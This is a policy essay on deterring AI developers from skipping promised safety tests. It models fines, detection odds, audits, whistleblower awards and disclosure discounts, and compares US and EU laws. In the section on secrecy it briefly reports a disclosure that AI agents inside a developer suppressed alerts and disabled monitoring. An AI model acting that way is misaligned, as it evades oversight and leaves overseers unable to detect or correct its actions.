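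Legislators could extend mandatory reporting from incidents to known violations of a safety framework. A board that learned that a promised test had not been done would then have to report it within, say, 15 days. Because this duty would apply only to violations the company knew about, it would give companies more reason not to look for them. It would therefore work best alongside a requirement to check, at each release, that every promised test took place, and to have a named executive sign the result. Failing to check would then also be a violation, which an auditor could detect by asking for the signed document.

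## Which mix of penalties, detection, rewards and disclosure would deter an AI developer?

Suppose the developer that skips its biological-weapons test has annual revenue of $50 billion, still gains $200 million by releasing the model two months early, and discounts future payments at 10 percent a year. These numbers are illustrative, but the gain is only about 2.4 percent of two months' revenue.

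### One developer under five policies

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation hardly affects a developer's decision to comply. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, and less in present value if the developer pays years later.

Legislators could replace the fixed fine with 3 percent of annual revenue, the EU's ceiling, which comes to $1.5 billion. If the detection probability stays at 10 percent and the developer pays after five years, the expected penalty is

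$1.5 billion × 0.1 / 1.1⁵ = $93 million

The fine is 1,500 times larger than before, yet skipping the test still earns the developer $107 million on average.

If audits at each release and awards for whistleblowers together raise the detection probability to 30 percent and cut the lag to two years, the expected penalty becomes

$1.5 billion × 0.3 / 1.1² = $372 million

The developer now loses $172 million on average by skipping the test, so it runs the test.

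Some developers will break the rule anyway, perhaps because a manager miscalculates or acts alone, and the authorities want to learn of it quickly. If they reduce the fine by 75 percent for self-disclosure, a developer that reports pays $375 million at once, slightly more than the $372 million it expects to lose by staying silent. At 76 percent it pays $360 million, so it reports. That is still more than the $200 million it gains by breaking the rule. Any reduction between about 76 and 86 percent therefore encourages reporting while still deterring violations. If reporting also costs $50 million in legal fees, the reduction has to be at least 79 percent to make reporting worthwhile.

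Forgiving the whole fine if the developer gives up its profit is too lenient. The developer gains $200 million, confesses, returns $200 million and ends up where it started, apart from its legal costs. If a court valued the head start at only $150 million, the developer would keep the other $50 million.

| Policy | Detection probability | Lag | Cost to a developer that skips the test | Average result |
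|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 10% | Any | At most $0.1 million | Gains about $200 million |
| Fine of 3% of revenue | 10% | 5 years | $93 million | Gains $107 million |
| The same fine with audits and awards | 30% | 2 years | $372 million | Loses $172 million |
| The same, with 76% off for reporting | 30% | 2 years | $360 million if it reports | Loses $160 million |
| The same, with full forgiveness and disgorgement | 30% | 2 years | $200 million if it reports | Breaks even |

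A law that offers full forgiveness therefore has to exclude knowing violations. The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues allows for this. Its safe harbors would reduce or waive penalties for organizations that find a violation through systematic audits, report it promptly and correct it, but would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases.

Even the 76 percent reduction could fail to deter if it never expires, because the developer could stay silent until it learned that an employee had complained or a journalist was asking questions, and only then confess. If it gets such a warning in two-thirds of the cases in which the authorities would have caught it, it pays $360 million in those cases and $1.5 billion in the other third. Its expected cost is then about $183 million, and skipping the test is profitable again. The authorities could offer the large reduction only to companies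 that report within, say, 30 days of the violation, and 50 percent to those that confess later. The expected cost would rise to about $248 million, and a developer that received a warning would still have good reason to confess.

### What if the gain, the detection probability or the lag is different?

The table shows the largest gain that a $1.5 billion fine can offset at a discount rate of 10 percent.

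| Detection probability | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 5 years | Paid after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $62 million | $47 million | $35 million |
| 10% | $124 million | $93 million | $70 million |
| 20% | $248 million | $186 million | $140 million |
| 30% | $372 million | $279 million | $210 million |
| 50% | $620 million | $466 million | $350 million |

For this developer, the chance of detection matters much more than how soon the fine is paid. If that chance is 30 percent, the fine deters a $200 million violation even if payment takes eight years. If it is 10 percent, even an immediate fine would not be enough, because its expected value would be only $150 million.

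The speed of punishment matters more if the developer is impatient. At a discount rate of 30 percent, a 30 percent chance of paying the penalty has an expected cost of $266 million if payment comes after two years, which is still enough to deter, but only $121 million if it comes after five, which is too little. A race between AI developers is a fairly strong reason to assume a high discount rate, so improving detection while leaving investigations as slow as those of BIS would be risky.

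A larger gain is the most serious problem. If the early release brought in $1 billion, or 12 percent of two months' revenue, deterrence would require an 81 percent chance of detection with a two-year lag. With a five-year lag, even certain punishment would not be enough. A revenue-based ceiling can therefore fail when competition is closest and a head start is worth most, unless the law also allows a fine of several times the gain.

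The gain from a violation may itself depend on enforcement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes compliance partly as a coordination problem, in which companies may all comply or all cut corners, and a mandatory minimum standard prevents the second outcome. If developers skip tests mainly because they fear falling behind, skipping might be worth $200 million to a developer whose competitor also skips, but only $50 million if the competitor runs its tests. An expected penalty of $93 million would then keep both companies testing if each trusted the other to do so, but it would not get them to start if both were skipping. An expected penalty of $372 million would lead each company to test regardless of what it thought the other was doing.

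### Why do the instruments depend on one another?

The expected penalty depends on the fine multiplied by the probability of detection, so better detection adds more when the fine is larger. Raising the detection probability from 10 to 30 percent and cutting the lag from five years to two adds $279 million to the expected penalty if the fine is $1.5 billion. If the fine is $1 million, it adds about $186,000, which would barely pay for one auditor.

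Large fines are also needed to fund whistleblower awards, which are paid out of them. One percent of a $1.5 billion fine would cover the roughly $13 million that the senior researcher in the earlier example needed. A law with fines this large could pay whistleblowers a far smaller share than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent and still persuade most of them to report. Smaller awards would also give people less reason to invent accusations.

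Disclosure programs depend on detection, as the reporting condition showed. With a 10 percent chance of paying a penalty after five years, this developer would report only if reporting cost it less than $93 million. A program that kept the cost that low would let the developer break the rule, report itself and keep more than half of its gain.

The instruments can also undermine each other. If a company reports a violation just before its employee does, the fine shrinks and the employee may receive nothing. Employees who foresee this might not raise the problem internally, even though internal complaints often prompt companies to report. A law could avoid this by granting an award to an employee whose internal complaint led to the company's disclosure. An award of ten percent of the reduced fine of $360 million would still be $36 million.

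### Could audits raise the detection probability to 30 percent?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a simple model of audits. It concerns data protection, but the arithmetic also applies to safety promises. An auditor checks m of a company's n safeguards and has a chance d of noticing a problem in each safeguard it checks. The chance of finding a particular problem within c yearly audits is

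1 − (1 − d × m/n)^c

If the auditor checks 8 safeguards out of 20 and notices 80 percent of the problems in them, the chance of discovering a violation is 32 percent after one audit and 69 percent after three. If the authorities punished 44 percent of the violations that auditors found, the chance of punishment after three yearly audits would be about 30 percent.

The two-year lag is harder to achieve. If auditors found the problem within three years, they would find it after about 1.7 years on average, which leaves three or four months to investigate and collect the fine. BIS took more than three years to investigate and collect fines from Cadence and Applied Materials. A five-year lag is more realistic, and the fine would still deter at a 10 percent discount rate.

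An AI auditor could raise the chance of discovery in a single audit from 32 to 80 percent by checking every promise in a framework instead of a sample. A framework with 50 promises is short enough for this. If forged records cut the chance of finding a violation in a checked safeguard (d) to 20 percent, three yearly audits that each sampled 8 of 20 safeguards would find the problem only 22 percent of the time.

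*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes a game between an auditor and a company that must remove people's data from a trained model. The auditor decides how closely to check and the company decides how far to comply, each without seeing the other's choice, as with an unannounced inspection. Checking more closely finds more violations but costs the auditor more.

In simple games of this kind, a larger fine can leave the number of violations unchanged. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $1 million, and the regulator values catching a violator at $20 million. Inspections are worthwhile only if more than 5 percent of companies break the rule. If legislators double the fine, half as many inspections provide the same deterrence. The regulator therefore inspects less and saves money, but about 5 percent of companies still break the rule. Legislators can prevent this by writing the number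 of audits into the law, as Illinois did when it required one every year.

Violations are easier to deter when larger ones are more likely to be noticed. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) studies companies that copy a competitor's model by training their own on its answers. The more text a company copies, the more likely the competitor is to notice. In the paper's economic model, a limited fine can stop the copying completely if detection is reliable, though fines also leave users worse off. A skipped biological-weapons test, by contrast, is no easier to notice when the early release is worth $1 billion than when it is worth $10 million, so deterrence depends more on the fine.

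### Could private investigators and insurers enforce the rules?

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed fine-insured bounties, which would leave most of the detection to private parties. Anyone who proved a violation would collect the fine as a bounty. Every company covered by the rule would have to carry insurance that pays the fine, so the investigator would still get the money even if the violator couldn't pay.

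If an insurer discounts at 10 percent a year and expects a 30 percent chance of paying $1.5 billion after two years, it would charge at least $372 million to a developer that refused to show its test results. A developer that showed complete results would pay very little. The saving on the premium is therefore larger than what the developer would gain by skipping the test.

The developer would pay the premium immediately, which removes much of the problem of delay. A developer that discounts at 30 percent a year treats a 30 percent chance of a $1.5 billion fine in five years as a cost of $121 million today. An insurer that discounts at 10 percent would charge $279 million for the same risk. Insurers may also be more willing to cover a fine with a fixed maximum than the unlimited damage from a catastrophe.

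As with any liability insurance, this works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. A developer could also skip a test deliberately, tip off a friendly investigator and share the insurer's $1.5 billion payout. The policy would therefore have to let the insurer recover the money from a developer that broke the rule on purpose.

Bounty hunters would also have a strong incentive to sue over ambiguous promises. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex might attract dozens of claims if each could yield $1.5 billion, and developers would respond by writing vaguer frameworks. Investigators would need access to internal records, which creates a risk of leaks. These bounties best suit duties that are easy to verify, such as having a signed result for every promised test.

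### Would the present laws deter this developer?

Whether the state laws would deter a developer depends partly on how courts count violations. Neither California's penalty clause nor New York's mentions days. But New York does fine developers by the day for failing to file an ownership statement, as Digital Policy Alert notes. That makes it harder to argue that each day of any other violation of its act counts as a separate violation.

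The table counts two violations: the skipped test and a false statement that the developer completed its assessment. It also includes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with bipartisan support. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million per day. The table assumes both violations continue until the developer is punished.

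| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at 10% detection, 5-year lag | Expected penalty at 30% detection, 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $2 million | $0.12 million | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $4 million | $0.25 million | $1 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | $4 million | $0.25 million | $1 million |
| AI Act (EU) | $1.5 billion | $93 million | $372 million |
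| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $3.7 billion after 5 years, $1.5 billion after 2 | $227 million | $362 million |

The state fines are far too small to deter a developer. Even with a 30 percent chance of detection and a two-year lag, offsetting the gain would take more than 800 violations at $1 million each. A developer that skipped all 50 tests promised for each of four releases would commit only 200 violations.

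The original versions would not have deterred this developer either. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and New York made similar cuts. Under the better detection assumptions, New York's original $30 million ceiling for a repeat violation would have produced an expected penalty of $7.4 million.

The state laws can still help detect violations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers that redact a published document to keep the full version for five years, which preserves some evidence for investigators. The act also makes large developers share the cost of running the new state office, so the office could hire more staff without depending on the state budget. The public can report critical safety incidents to that office. Illinois's audits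 are the most useful addition, but a violation found by an auditor would lead to a fine of a few million dollars at most.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter a violation if detection improves. With 30 percent detection and a two-year lag, the Commission would have to impose a fine of about $807 million, more than half of the maximum, to offset the $200 million gain. No one knows yet whether it will impose fines that large on AI developers. It also offers no awards to whistleblowers, so it would have to rely on its own demands for documents and on unpaid informants.

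Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum fine grows while a violation remains hidden, which largely makes up for the delay in detection. But a developer could shorten the violation by secretly running the test after the release and correcting its report two months later. Two 60-day violations would bring a maximum fine of $120 million, or $30 million after adjusting for the chance of detection and the delay. Daily fines encourage developers to fix violations quickly, which is good for safety, but they need a large minimum to deter a violation planned to last only two months.

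The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger on detection. It would require a yearly independent audit of large developers and forbid the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. For the largest companies, licensed verifiers would also assess risk management at least every six months, according to PolicyRisk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. A developer that ignored a 45-day order could owe $10 million a day, or $450 million in total, and could hardly hide a public release. However, Congress has not passed the bill, which would also prevent states from making their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

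### What can older laws add?

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack shows that authorities can act quickly when a violation is public. OpenAI announced the hack on July 21, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued on November 16, less than four months after the announcement, but a final judgment could still take years.

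California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

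Having to give up its profits would not deter the developer in the example, because it would lose the $200 million only if the authorities caught it. With a 30 percent chance of detection and a two-year lag, the expected loss is $50 million. A court order that restricts its business could cost much more. The $807 million needed for deterrence is about six days of the developer's revenue, so an order that delayed its next model by a few weeks might be enough. The developer can't easily predict whether a court would go that far under a general statute, so it may give the possibility little weight.

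### Would stronger enforcement harm smaller developers?

Audits and paperwork take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million audit costs 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 0.8 percent for one with $600 million. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors.

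Revenue thresholds reduce this problem, as does the FRONTIER Act's plan to limit its twice-yearly assessments to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a small developer's model can be just as dangerous, and a percentage fine deters small companies less. Suppose the company with $600 million in revenue gains $20 million by skipping a test. A fine of 3 percent of its revenue would be $18 million, and the expected penalty would be $4.5 million with a 30 percent chance of detection and a two-year delay. To deter the company, the fine would have to be about $81 million, which is more than an eighth of its annual revenue.

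A government could spare small companies much of the cost of safety rules, without exempting them, by paying for their audits and limiting the requirements to a short list of tests. It could also withhold permission to release a model until the company submits the test results, which would make deterrence depend less on what the company can pay.

### Would developers move away?

A developer can't escape the main AI laws just by moving its offices, because they also apply to companies that sell from elsewhere. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company would have to give up its customers there to escape the act, and the same is true of the European Union's law.

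Some developers might leave the European market to avoid its rules. If compliance cost a developer $300 million a year and it made $3 billion in profit there, it would stay. A company facing the same cost with only $20 million in European profit might leave. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that strict safety requirements can slow the adoption of AI or drive a provider out of the market.

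Large fines give a company little extra reason to leave if it intends to comply and trusts the courts to recognize that it has. Vague rules give it a stronger reason, because it could then be fined $1.5 billion by mistake. If a decision carries a 1 percent chance of a mistaken fine two years later, the expected loss from that decision is about $12 million.

Location matters more for models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer could train and run them in a place with no safety law and never offer them to customers elsewhere. State laws would have little power over that work, so regulating it would require federal rules or agreements between governments.

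### Would developers become more secretive?

Larger penalties may lead developers to publish less, since their disclosures can be used against them. According to Boone, California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own disclosures, including a report that AI agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta also pointed to a study in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

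Beri and Baker warn that very high sanctions and correspondingly large awards could make AI companies more hostile to later regulation. Companies might use a generous whistleblower program as an argument against audits. Beri and Baker suggest it may be better to introduce such programs slowly, for example by extending them to more laws over time.

This is a good reason to separate honest research findings from violations. A law could exempt a company from penalties for discovering that its model behaves badly, while still punishing it for hiding a result it had to report. New York's act already protects a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Mandatory publication would also help, because a developer that discloses a problem would no longer look worse than a competitor that is allowed to keep quiet.

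The drawback of moving slowly is that developers will make many decisions about powerful models before the stronger penalties apply. Legislators could first introduce audits and reduce fines for developers that disclose their own violations, and announce a date when the higher maximum penalty takes effect. Developers would then have time and good reason to find and correct old mistakes before that date.

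### Do customers and investors already punish unsafe developers?

Critics of stronger enforcement can argue that a developer has far more to lose from a scandal than from a fine. If investors value the company in the example at $500 billion, a permanent 0.16 percent fall in its value would cost it $807 million, as much as the fine needed to deter it at 30 percent detection and a two-year lag. At 10 percent detection and a five-year lag, a 0.64 percent fall would match the fine needed.

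OpenAI's behavior after the Hugging Face hack gives this argument some support. The Next Web reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, although no law required it to. But the hack was already public and had an outside victim. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same article doubted that all companies would slow down voluntarily, saying that only the leaders are in a position to.

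The foreign bribery cases suggest that the size of this loss depends on whom a company has wronged. Bribing companies that were also charged with financial fraud lost 19 percent of their value on average, but those that had only paid bribes suffered no significant loss of reputation. A 19 percent loss would cost the developer $95 billion, easily enough to deter a $200 million violation. A skipped safety test would probably cause a loss between these two.

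Tsoy (October 2026) models how far the market encourages safety without any law. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, adds its own training and decides how much to sell. The businesses, not the provider, bear the cost of accidents such as bad legal advice, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

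Competition generally leads the businesses that use an AI model to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider that builds the model may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't fully compensate it for the benefit its training brings to all its customers. Market pressure may therefore be weakest on the provider, which is the company the AI safety laws regulate.

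The model also shows how fines for accidents would affect the businesses. As long as they do some safety training of their own, the total amount of training data behind each business's model is

(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b measures how costly accidents are when training is poor, A is how strongly a business's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of training data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. Larger fines raise b. If β is 1, doubling b increases the training data by 41 percent, and doubling the data requires quadrupling b. So fines for accidents improve safety gradually, whereas a minimum standard can require a particular level of safety immediately.

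Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, however, with a working audit procedure and sufficiently large fines. Tsoy's model also covers only smaller, more frequent errors, not catastrophic risks. Customers can learn from these errors, because a chatbot that gives bad advice soon produces complaints, but they have no such experience of an AI system that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Reputational damage also depends on detection, since customers and investors can't punish a violation they never hear about. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reflects this by making compliance conditional on its cost being less than ρ × (F + L), where ρ is the chance of detection, F is the fine and L is the additional loss, such as lost business. If critics are right that L is large, the government can keep F small but still needs audits and informants to raise ρ. If L is small, the same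 audits and informants make a large fine effective.
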